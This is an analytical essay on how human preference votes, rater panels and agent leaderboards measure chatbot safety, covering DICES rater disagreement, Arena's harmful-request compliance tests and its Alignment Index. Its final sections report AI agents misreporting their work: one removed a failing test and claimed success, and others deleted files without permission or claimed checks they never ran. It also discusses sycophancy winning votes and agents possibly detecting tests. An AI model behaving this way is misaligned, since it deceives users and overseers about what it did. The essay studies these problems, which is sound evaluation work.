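Ties also make a ranking less precise. A thousand comparisons produce about 900 decided votes overall but only 350 on safety, so the estimated share of wins is about 1.6 times as uncertain on safety. HUMAINE's published score also counts a tie as half a win, so a model that wins 60% of the decided votes on both questions leads by 63 rating points overall but only 24 on safety.

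A larger sample would fix the lack of precision, but not the more serious problem that the decided votes may reflect something other than safety. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, ten include a dangerous request. Model A handles all ten better and wins the safety vote each time. In the other 990, participants declare 650 ties, and model B wins 52% of the remaining 340 votes because its tone is more reassuring. B therefore ranks as the safer model, with 177 votes to A's 173.

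HUMAINE's question makes such a result more likely because it covers reliability and transparency as well as ethics and safety, so a participant might reasonably vote for the model that cited its sources. The safety vote may also partly reflect the overall verdict. Prolific found that one factor explains 65% of the variation across the five questions, which it attributes to a *halo effect*, where a general liking for a model influences every specific judgment of it.

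The votes on trust still carry some information. In about 17% of decisive comparisons, participants chose an overall winner that they had rated lower on at least one of the other four questions. The cases where they rated the winner lower on trust were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, where people have reason to think about trust.

Petrova and colleagues conclude that a safety comparison needs scenarios designed to raise safety questions, such as requests for advice where a mistake could be serious. That seems right, but it shifts control of the prompts to researchers, so the result no longer reflects how often such requests occur in ordinary use.

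### SEAL Showdown and votes cast during ordinary use

Paying people to start conversations may produce prompts they otherwise wouldn't write. Scale AI tries to avoid this by collecting votes for its leaderboard while people are already using a chatbot. The participants are contributors to Outlier, the platform Scale uses to hire people for data work. They get free access to leading AI models through a chat app, which occasionally offers to show a second model's answer beside the usual one. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes the product manager, Janie Gu, as saying that participation is "voluntary and unpaid".

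Users decide whether to skip a comparison before they see either answer, so the content of the answers can't affect who agrees to compare them. This is an improvement on a site where people may be more likely to vote after a refusal. The votes are also less concentrated than Arena's. People with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total.

Scale AI's own figures don't support the description of the rankings as "representative" in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025). The median user is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree, although its "college" category includes current students. Many users also grade or write AI answers as a job, which may have taught them standards that the public doesn't share. Showdown's users are well described, however, which is an advantage over Arena.

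When Scale's ranking launched in September 2025, GPT-5 Chat was first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. That order depends on style control, which adjusts for length and formatting and which Scale extended to loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first before the adjustment, as it was in HUMAINE, and fourth after it. The two panels' raw votes therefore agree more closely than their published rankings do.

Gu reported that Gemini rose to tie for first place among users over 50 and among users in Africa and Oceania. HUMAINE also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, so the age result may be real. But Showdown lowers a model's rank only when another model beats it by more than the margin of error. Small groups have wider margins, so more models will tie for first place in them whatever people prefer. Africa has 8.6% of Showdown's users and Oceania has 2.1%.

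The most useful results concern people's jobs, which Scale knows from their résumés. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* that professionals and the public ask different questions about the same subject. Healthcare workers wrote 11% of all health prompts, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. A "health" leaderboard category therefore mixes two populations with different needs, and a model that refuses clinical questions would mainly frustrate one of them.

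Profession also affected which models people preferred. Adding it to the ranking formula improved the fit by 393 on a scale where chance alone would give about 209. When Gu and colleagues also accounted for topic, the improvement fell to 305, about half as far above chance. The remainder suggests that people in different jobs judge differently even on the same broad topic. For coding, software engineers gave the Claude 4.5 models higher scores than other users did. With over 100,000 battles, though, an effect can be statistically significant even if it is small.

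Scale sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, some of whose models it ranks. It promises not to sell or share data from the same source as the leaderboard until the data are at least 60 days old. Gu argues that this stops developers from tuning their models to the test. The delay should stop them from memorizing recent prompts, but people's tastes don't change completely in two months, so a developer could still buy older votes and learn what this group of users likes.

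### Whether recruited participants also reward flattery

A flattering version of GPT-4o caused trouble for OpenAI, and the evidence suggests that recruiting a better sample of users would not have been enough on its own to get that version rejected.

In *PRISM-X*, an AI judge scored each model's conversation for sycophancy from 1 to 10. Each additional point was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length and other traits. Participants rewarded specific, detailed answers about twice as strongly. The researchers had also trained two models on the original PRISM ratings. Both became more sycophantic than the model they started from, but participants still preferred them.

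Prolific found a similar pattern in HUMAINE. In the pooled votes, a model that was more sycophantic by one standard deviation had 33% higher odds of winning. Much of that came from differences between models. With each model's general strength held constant, the increase was 12%, equivalent to a lead of about 20 rating points. More effective answers had a larger advantage than more sycophantic ones, so participants weren't simply voting for praise. But a company that trained its model on the pooled votes would give flattery too much weight.

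One recruited panel showed almost no preference for agreeable answers. Its 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four answers for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) found that the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 16.5% of the dataset's English-language comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%.

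Community Alignment's design may explain the difference. The researchers wrote many of the opening prompts in advance, and an annotator has little reason to enjoy a compliment meant for someone else. The four answers were also designed to express different values, and in about two-thirds of the comparisons they were equally agreeable. A fair test would have people judge flattering answers to both their own messages and a stranger's.

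### Why representative people may write unusual prompts

Recruitment addresses who takes part, which is the first step toward a vote. Researchers know how many older people took part, for example, and can recruit more if there are too few. Quotas and reweighting don't control what participants ask.

An AI classifier labeled 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations as information seeking, compared with 24% of conversations in the ChatGPT study and about 40% of Arena's English battles in 2025. Only 2.4% of HUMAINE's were requests for technical assistance. The difference is large, although the categories aren't identical and the sample output that Petrova and colleagues gave the classifier already had "information_seeking" filled in, which may have encouraged that label. Someone with 15 minutes and no particular problem to solve will probably ask about something they are curious about, while people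 at work are more likely to paste in a broken spreadsheet or a draft email.

In other panels, researchers direct the prompts more openly. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of values from several countries, points out that Community Alignment told annotators to write about something that represented their values. This is a sensible way to study disagreement about values, but it can't show how often people raise such subjects.

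Paid participants may also avoid risky requests. They have given consent to a research team, their account is linked to their earnings, and on HUMAINE an AI system monitored their messages for low effort and attempts to manipulate the system. Someone who wanted to get into an ex-partner's email account would have good reasons not to ask there. Kirk and colleagues classed just 0.06% of PRISM's content as toxic, even though they had asked for controversial topics. At that rate, its 8,011 opening prompts would include about five toxic ones. In WildChat, where people chatted for their own purposes, 6.05% of messages were classed as toxic, although the two studies may have measured different things.

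No study appears to have measured this caution directly by comparing what the same people ask in a paid study and in private. Until someone does, a low refusal rate in a paid panel could mean either that the model is permissive or that nobody asked it for anything dangerous.

Paying participants also creates a risk that they will have a chatbot do the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked people on Prolific and another paid platform, MTurk, whom they would most like to have dinner with. Among the answers the researchers suspected an AI had written, 34.8% named someone connected with science, compared with 0.7% of the answers they judged to be human. If participants in a preference study did the same, the prompts would reflect the topics an AI model tends to choose, while the records would still show a representative group of people.

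Replacing the participants with AI models doesn't work well either. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each member of their panel, using that person's profile. The simulated panel ranked the four models in the right order overall. But when it held its own conversations, it picked the real person's favorite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and it discussed different subjects than the real panel did.

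Geographic coverage is also narrow. HUMAINE's main results cover only the US and the UK, though Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes extending the pool to other regions. PRISM reached many more countries, but only through English speakers who work on Prolific. Such a worker in Nairobi or Jakarta may have more in common with one in London than with most of their neighbors.

Finally, a panel can choose only among the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, in samples matched to each country's population, and had them choose among answers written to express different values. They then compared these choices with the answers 21 AI models gave to the same prompts. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the models leaned toward secular and individualist values. Someone grieving who would have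 liked a religious reply might never be offered one, and would have to vote between two secular answers. The same applies to safety, because if both models in a battle comply with a request, no vote can show that the person would have preferred a refusal.

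## Many raters judging the same conversations

PRISM and HUMAINE couldn't fully separate people's tastes from their choice of prompts. Researchers can do so by fixing the conversations in advance and having many people with known characteristics label each one. If every rater labels every conversation, the gap between two groups is

gap = average over conversations of (share of group 1 that says "unsafe" − share of group 2 that says "unsafe")

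Both shares refer to the same conversation, so the prompts can't cause the gap. But the design doesn't isolate any single trait, because researchers can't assign age or ethnicity at random. A gap between older and younger raters might reflect differences in education, or which older people sign up for paid online work.

### The DICES conversations and their raters

The best-known collection of this kind is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. It has two sets of conversations.

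| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Raters dropped for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after the drops |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Who rated what | Each rater saw some conversations | Every rater saw all of them |

Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups on a single conversation.

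The conversations are unusually provocative because the people who wrote them were told to draw an undesirable or unsafe reply from an early Google chatbot. In DICES-350, 22% of the conversations are about race, 14% about politics and 10% about gender. Such conversations suit a study of disagreement, since nearly everyone would agree that an ordinary recipe is safe. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judge only the chatbot's last reply.

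Raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the overall label "unsafe", so a reply that promoted a brand could get the same label as one that encouraged violence. About 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

This rule also makes the label sensitive to carelessness. Suppose a distracted rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions, at random. With 16 questions, that rater would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, and with 24 questions, 38%. Rates from the two sets are therefore hard to compare. Even within one set, where everyone answers the same questions, a difference in carelessness between groups can look like a difference in values.

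### Separating single traits from combinations

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 US raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called it unsafe. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

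The groups had only 25 and 23 members, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is evidence that groups can disagree sharply about a single reply, but not that they usually do.

To look for general patterns, they combined both DICES sets, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 100,000 overall ratings. One strict rater can produce hundreds of "unsafe" labels, which shouldn't count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about that person's ethnic group. A *multilevel model* deals with this by giving each rater a baseline strictness and each conversation a baseline level of provocation, then estimating what traits add:

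tendency to say "unsafe" = rater's baseline + conversation's baseline + effects of single traits + effects of combinations of traits

The last term matters because effects can cancel out. Suppose that in one ethnic group, 40% of women and 20% of men call a reply unsafe, while in another group of the same size the figures are reversed. Women and men then both average 30%, and so do the two ethnic groups. An analyst who looked at gender and ethnicity separately would find no difference between groups.

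The model is also *Bayesian*, so it gives a probability for each possible size of an effect instead of a single yes-or-no result. For example, Homan and colleagues put the chance that men and women differ at all at 89%, that the difference is big enough to matter at 83%, and that it is large at 38%.

Ethnicity alone had no clear effect for most groups, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. In the model's estimates, Indigenous women would call a conversation unsafe 20% of the time when experts had rated it benign and 53% of the time when experts had rated it extreme. For White women, the two figures differed by only 11 percentage points.

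These results come from small groups, including 10 Indigenous raters and 24 East Asian raters of both genders. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that adding combinations barely improved the model's predictions. The effects of these combinations are plausible, but they need testing on new raters.

Age had a strong effect of its own, but its direction is unclear. The paper's discussion describes younger raters as more likely to say "unsafe", but one passage in its results reports the opposite. In the lynching example, 67% of raters in Generation X or older chose "unsafe", compared with 55% of those in Generation Z. The data are public, so someone could settle the question.

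### Whether the ratings repeat

A difference between groups' ratings means less if the same people would rate differently next time. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 96 people rate the 990 conversations, then repeated this four months later with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part before. In both rounds, they recruited raters in the US and India from two pools and aimed for 40 ratings per conversation.

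In the second round, about a quarter of the conversations split the raters almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A small panel can't label such conversations reliably. If 60% of all potential raters think a reply is safe and 40% think it is unsafe, a random panel of three will vote "unsafe" by majority 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time.

Some raters also contradicted themselves. Of the 19 who took part twice, 11 changed at least ten answers. Ten changes would be trivial among thousands of answers, but one rater changed 3,199, or about 13% even if that person had answered all 25 questions about all 990 conversations both times. Nobody knows whether such raters had changed their minds or weren't paying attention.

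American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did, and women agreed with one another more than men did. The paper's abstract also mentions significant differences between the two recruitment platforms, but in the results section those differences were not statistically significant. The smaller platform's pool had only 24 people in the second round, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

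### How much a rater's background explains

Newer studies give a better idea of how large group differences are. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 paid participants rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Personal traits, including demographics, values and empathy, explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

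The request in a prompt therefore affects ratings far more than the reader's traits do. But as in HUMAINE, traits that barely predict one person's rating can shift a group's average. Li and colleagues found that people who had seen more toxic behavior online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

The wording of the question also affects the size of the gap. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. When raters were asked how harmful they themselves found an image, a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher rating than a man (50% would mean no difference), and a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher rating than a White rater. When they were asked how harmful other people would find the image, the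 figures fell to 52% and 53%. A study that asks raters how other people would react will therefore find less disagreement than one that asks for their own reactions.

Safety ratings also vary with where raters come from. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of the eight, knowing a rater's cultural region improved predictions of their safety ratings after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

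They then divided countries into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of most datasets. DICES-990 had 130 such items. Of these, 23 seemed unsafe only to the group that includes the US and 107 only to the group that includes India, so an American panel would have rated those 107 safe.

The 10% figure uses a low threshold, counting any item for which this pattern was more likely than not. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability above 70%, the share fell to about 3%. Even 3% could matter to a company whose chatbot answers millions of people in India.

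### Training models on different groups' ratings

Differences between raters can also carry over into models trained on their ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each scored five replies to gender-related prompts from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All 1,761 replies came from one model without safety filters. Each reply got only about three ratings, so the results depend on the study's statistical model much more than those of DICES-350 do.

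Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. The figure comes from a model of odds, so it probably means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. In that case, if half of women rated a reply above some point on the scale, about 45% of men would. Black participants rated replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The paper lists no significant effect for country.

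Ali and colleagues then trained copies of seven models on equal amounts of data from different groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

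This is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behavior, but not that some groups' ratings produce better models. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of White or liberal raters. Black participants might have found the model trained on their ratings more emotionally aware than the alternative. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask each group to rate the finished models.

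The method of combining ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group. Compared with an untrained model, the fall in toxicity was:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 points |
| The average for each reply | 22.9 points |
| The majority rating | 15.8 points |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

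Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer. The comparison with majority voting supports them, but averaging worked almost as well as preserving disagreement, even though it also removes the record of who disagreed. The advantage over majority voting may come from keeping information about how toxic people found a reply, which voting discards. A lack of data more simply explains the poor result for full agreement, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies and the method would have left only about 260 to learn from.

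### Disagreement as noise or information

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as error and removed it with a majority vote or an average. This is reasonable because raters misread instructions, get tired and contradict themselves, and some are simply stricter than others. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that differences in strictness hid real differences in the quality of conversations with recommendation chatbots. Raters seemed to agree on almost nothing until the analysis adjusted for how strictly each person rated, which revealed a shared view of which conversations were better.

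That adjustment makes sense for ranking chatbots, but a person's strictness can also reflect an opinion about what is unsafe. Suppose one group calls 30% of a chatbot's replies unsafe and another calls 50% unsafe, but both rank the replies in the same order. Subtracting each group's average preserves that order but hides how many replies the second group finds unsafe, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release the chatbot.

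Expert raters also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI answers about mental health. One gave 92% of the answers the same low score for boundary-setting, while another spread scores across the higher end of the scale. The study attributes this to different standards for an adequate answer. Averaging the scores would produce a standard that none of the experts held.

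Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to distinguish raters' errors from their opinions in DICES-350 without asking the raters anything more. They used an AI model to mark features of each conversation, such as whether the user asked for advice or the chatbot changed the subject. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted "unsafe" labels from these features, and compared these rules with ones fitted to expert labels.

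Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the instructions told them to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should reduce this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but the raters had a point, since the instructions didn't say whether dodging a harmful remark was good enough. Judgments also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

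Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and differences in values often overlap, because clarifying the instructions requires a value judgment. Their rules also describe patterns in the labels but don't prove why raters chose them. The method is still useful because it identifies which disagreements a developer could fix and which need a decision.

A majority vote hides all of this, and its result depends on who the raters are. In the lynching example, 59% of the DICES raters said "unsafe", so the majority label is "unsafe". If one rater in eight had been Black and everyone else had voted like the White raters, only about 40% would have said "unsafe", and the label would have changed to "safe". A developer who saw only that label would not know that 70% of Black raters had said "unsafe".

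For most demographic groups in DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding underrepresented groups' rules to the majority's, so that a chatbot's developer takes every group's concerns into account. But each added rule can only make more replies count as unsafe. If ten groups each objected to a different 2% of replies, the combined rules would reject 20%. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that sees harm could lead to over-refusal. As an alternative, they mention adapting a model to the place where people use it.

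Going against the majority doesn't always protect a minority group, either. In DICES-350, the safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have noticed breaches that the crowd missed or applied company rules that most people don't care about.

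### What labels of harm leave out

These studies come close to testing whether people outside a conversation would side with a chatbot that refuses, but they measure something different. A DICES rater judges whether one reply is unsafe, without seeing an alternative. Raters can't record that a safe reply should have been more helpful, so the labels can't reveal over-refusal.

Calling an answer harmful is also different from preferring a refusal. Someone might find a crude joke offensive and still want the chatbot to tell it. Li and colleagues' participants saw only prompts, so their ratings don't show which reply they would have wanted. Ali and colleagues asked about both toxicity and helpfulness, but showed one reply at a time, from a model chosen for its lack of safety filters. Neither study had people choose between a refusal and an answer to the same prompt.

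The choice of material also limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images that an earlier set of trained raters had disagreed about. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. The gaps between groups would probably be much smaller across ordinary use, where fewer prompts are provocative. The DICES conversations also came from a chatbot that predates ChatGPT, and people might disagree less, or about different things, when judging a newer model's longer and more careful replies.

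## Safety tests that take prompts from users and verdicts from models

People can label a few hundred short conversations, as the DICES raters did, but would struggle to keep up with AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks that may each take dozens of steps. Arena now runs two safety evaluations of agents. Both use requests from Arena's visitors but don't ask visitors to vote. One measures how often agents help with harmful requests, and the other checks for misbehavior during ordinary work.

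### How Arena tests agents on harmful requests

Arena released its agent safety leaderboard on December 3, 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that it thought a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection or real accounts. A separate set of models graded every run on whether the agent had actually helped.

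That makes 3,675 runs per model and 55,125 in total. The agents complied in about 15% of them. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied most often, at 44.2%. With 735 requests, the margin of error is at most about 1.3 percentage points for Inkling and 2 points for Kimi, so the gap between them is probably real for requests like these.

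Taking prompts from users and verdicts from models fixes a problem with user votes, because a man who asks for a message to frighten his former partner doesn't also judge the response.

Grading whole runs also reveals behavior that a vote on the final answer could miss. Agents went on to comply in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, but in only 2.1% of those that began with a written reply. If every run began in one of these two ways, the average compliance rate of 15% implies that about 52% began with a tool call.

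Making agents write first would not necessarily make them safe. Many of the opening replies were probably refusals, and in those cases the agent wrote first because it was refusing. The order still matters, because in 29.5% of cases the agent refused only after it had taken some action. A chatbot that refuses at the end of its answer may have revealed part of what the user wanted, while an agent with access to a real email account may already have sent the message.

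### Why compliance is 15% by one count and 28.8% by another

Arena also counted the requests that a model helped with in at least one of its five runs. By this measure, average compliance rises from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash's rises from 44.2% to 68.3%.

The two figures answer different questions about the same runs. If p is the chance that a model helps with a particular request in one run, then

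compliance per run = average of p over all requests

compliance in at least one of five runs = average of 1 − (1 − p)^5 over all requests

The gap depends on how consistently the model responds to the same request. If MiniMax M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of helping with every request, it would help at least once with about 95% of them. If its response to each request never varied, both figures would be 44.2%. The actual figure of 68.3% lies between 44.2% and 95%, so the model reliably helps with some requests, reliably refuses others and is unpredictable on the rest.

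The averages also show how often a model repeated its mistake. At a rate of 15% per run, a set of five runs contained an average of 0.75 compliant runs. Only 28.8% of the sets contained any, so those sets averaged 2.6. A model that helped with a request at all therefore did so in about half of its attempts. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the average was 3.2 out of five.

The increase occurs because more attempts give an unpredictable model more chances to comply. 凤凰网科技 describes it as a model's defenses loosening when someone keeps asking, which is misleading because no person followed up on a refusal and the figures don't show models becoming more willing. The rate per run better indicates how often a single request will succeed, while the figure for repeated runs is more relevant to someone who can start again after a refusal. That figure depends on the number of attempts, so a result for five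 runs isn't comparable with one for ten.

### What a low compliance rate can hide

All 735 requests are harmful, so the test can't show whether Inkling 2 Small recognizes harmful requests well or refuses many harmless ones too.

A low compliance rate may also reflect a lack of skill. The graders judged whether the agent had helped, and an agent that tries to break into a computer and fails hasn't helped much. This may partly explain why compliance was lower for cyberattacks (11.6%) than for fraud (18.9%), since a cyberattack may require many technical steps, while writing a convincing lie is easy for a language model. If so, compliance with cyberattack requests could rise as models improve, even if they become no more willing to help.

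The average compliance rate is about seven points higher for fraud requests than for cyberattack requests, so the overall rate depends on what Arena's users ask for. The fraud figure is therefore more useful than the overall rate to a bank worried about scams.

The 735 requests also do not show how common harmful requests are. They make up about 0.4% of the conversations Arena searched, but Arena selected them for a test and may have left out duplicates and unclear cases. Any test that relies on what users happen to ask will also cover rare harms poorly. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a request for help with a chemical weapon, a search of 180,000 conversations would find about two, too few to compare models.

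The sandbox could also affect behavior. IT之家 reported that Arena, when announcing its funding in October, argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. An agent in the sandbox might likewise detect the test from the missing internet connection and fake accounts. Some agents might then become more cautious, and others might treat the task as a harmless exercise.

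Arena calls this release a preview and plans to test closed models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, in the same way. For now, the ranking covers only open-weight models.

### A safety index that also counts harmless requests

Two days before Arena's release, the testing company Artificial Analysis published an index that penalizes models for refusing too much. The index, described in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public sets of prompts with one that the company wrote to test whether refusals hold up under pressure. It includes harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, and a model gains points for refusing the harmful ones and for answering the harmless ones.

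| | Arena's agent safety leaderboard | Artificial Analysis's Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Conversations with Arena's users | Four public test sets and one new set |
| Harmful requests | 735, on cyberattacks, fraud and privacy | Harms that almost everyone condemns |
| Harmless requests | None | Included in the score |
| Models | 15, all open-weight | 56, both open-weight and closed |

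The final score averages the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 97%. With equal weights, B leads 91 to 87.5. If refusals count double, A leads 90 to 89. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by the seriousness of the harms the test covers. That is reasonable for chemical weapons, but the same weights would be a poor choice for evaluating a homework helper.

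The index also depends on who chose the harms. The company started with those that its industry partners said worried them most, and it developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. These exclusions make the verdicts easier to defend, but they also remove many of the cases on which people disagree. Some of Arena's requests do involve invasions of privacy, an area the other index avoids.

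Researchers who write or collect prompts, rather than wait for users to supply them, can include enough requests about rare, serious harms and match each type with harmless ones. But developers can train their models on public test sets, and the prompts may not resemble what people type. Fresh user requests help with both problems, although Arena shares conversation data with developers, so its requests may not be new to them.

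Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate safety filters. It omits the filters to imitate someone determined to misuse a model, who could download an open-weight model and run it without one. The test is less useful to a company that plans to add its own filter. A closed model's score may reflect its maker's filters as well as the model itself.

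The two rankings can be compared only on the open-weight models that appear in both. Even then, a model could do well on one and badly on the other for good reasons. It might reliably refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry them out when it has tools, and Artificial Analysis has left malicious tool use for a later version. Or it might refuse too many harmless requests, which would lower its rank only on the index that includes them.

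### How Agent Arena measures ordinary work

Most people who use an agent aren't trying to harm anyone, but their agents can still do damage. Arena studies this through Agent Arena, a leaderboard it launched in June 2026. Visitors give an agent a task, such as writing code or researching a subject. They see one agent at a time, so they have no pair of answers to vote on.

The site assigns a model to each session at random and then measures what happens. Arena began with five signals:

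- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise and complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user corrected it.
- **Bash recovery:** how quickly the agent recovered from an error on the command line.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

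For each signal, Arena estimates

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

The second average usually counts every model equally. Arena weights the sessions to correct for how often it assigned each model, and gives recent sessions more influence. Suppose three models complete 80%, 70% and 60% of their tasks. The overall average is 70%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model with an 80% success rate joins, the average rises to 72.5% and every existing model's effect falls by 2.5 points, but their order stays the same.

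Random assignment is a major strength because it stops difficult users or tasks from collecting around one model. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions in which people had chosen their own agents. Zhang warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

The guarantee applies only to complete sets of sessions. It can fail when a signal uses only some of them, because the model may affect which sessions are included. Arena's original measure of bash recovery, for example, used only sessions in which something had gone wrong. Suppose agent A makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks, all on difficult problems, and quickly fixes half of them. Agent B makes 400 errors, mostly typing mistakes, and quickly fixes 90% of them. B would score higher for recovery, although it left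 40 errors unresolved and A left only 25.

Arena replaced this measure in October with the number of failures per command, so that an agent that makes no errors gets credit. It had changed how it measured steerability two weeks earlier for a similar reason. It also replaced the simple rules it used to detect command-line failures with a model judge. The rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as errors. Many models' scores shifted, although the models had not changed.

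Confirmed success has a version of this problem that a better definition can't easily fix, because users choose whether to click. Suppose two agents each succeed in 700 of 1,000 tasks, and a fifth of each agent's satisfied users click "approve". If a fifth of one agent's dissatisfied users click "disapprove", its measured success rate is 70%. If only a tenth of the other agent's dissatisfied users do, its measured rate is 82%.

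### What the Alignment Index adds

User approval is an especially poor guide to whether an agent is honest. In one session Zhang describes, a coding agent had to update a set of tests. It removed one it couldn't get to work, then cheerfully told the user in a summary that it had converted them all. A user who read only the summary might well have clicked "approve".

Arena calls it *bluffing* when an agent presents work as finished but could have admitted it was incomplete. The Alignment Index, launched on October 8, 2026, counts bluffing against a model, along with unauthorized actions and misattributed statements. Arena is right to look beyond users' reactions, because users who have been deceived can't report it.

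The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena reported that newer generations of models generally did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

A model that does well on this index is not necessarily good at the work. IT之家 reported that Claude Opus 5.5 placed sixth for alignment, with several OpenAI models near the top. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) on November 22, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting was second of 69 models, and no OpenAI model ranked above it. The two lists cover different models and dates, but a company picking a coding agent could choose differently depending on which list it used.

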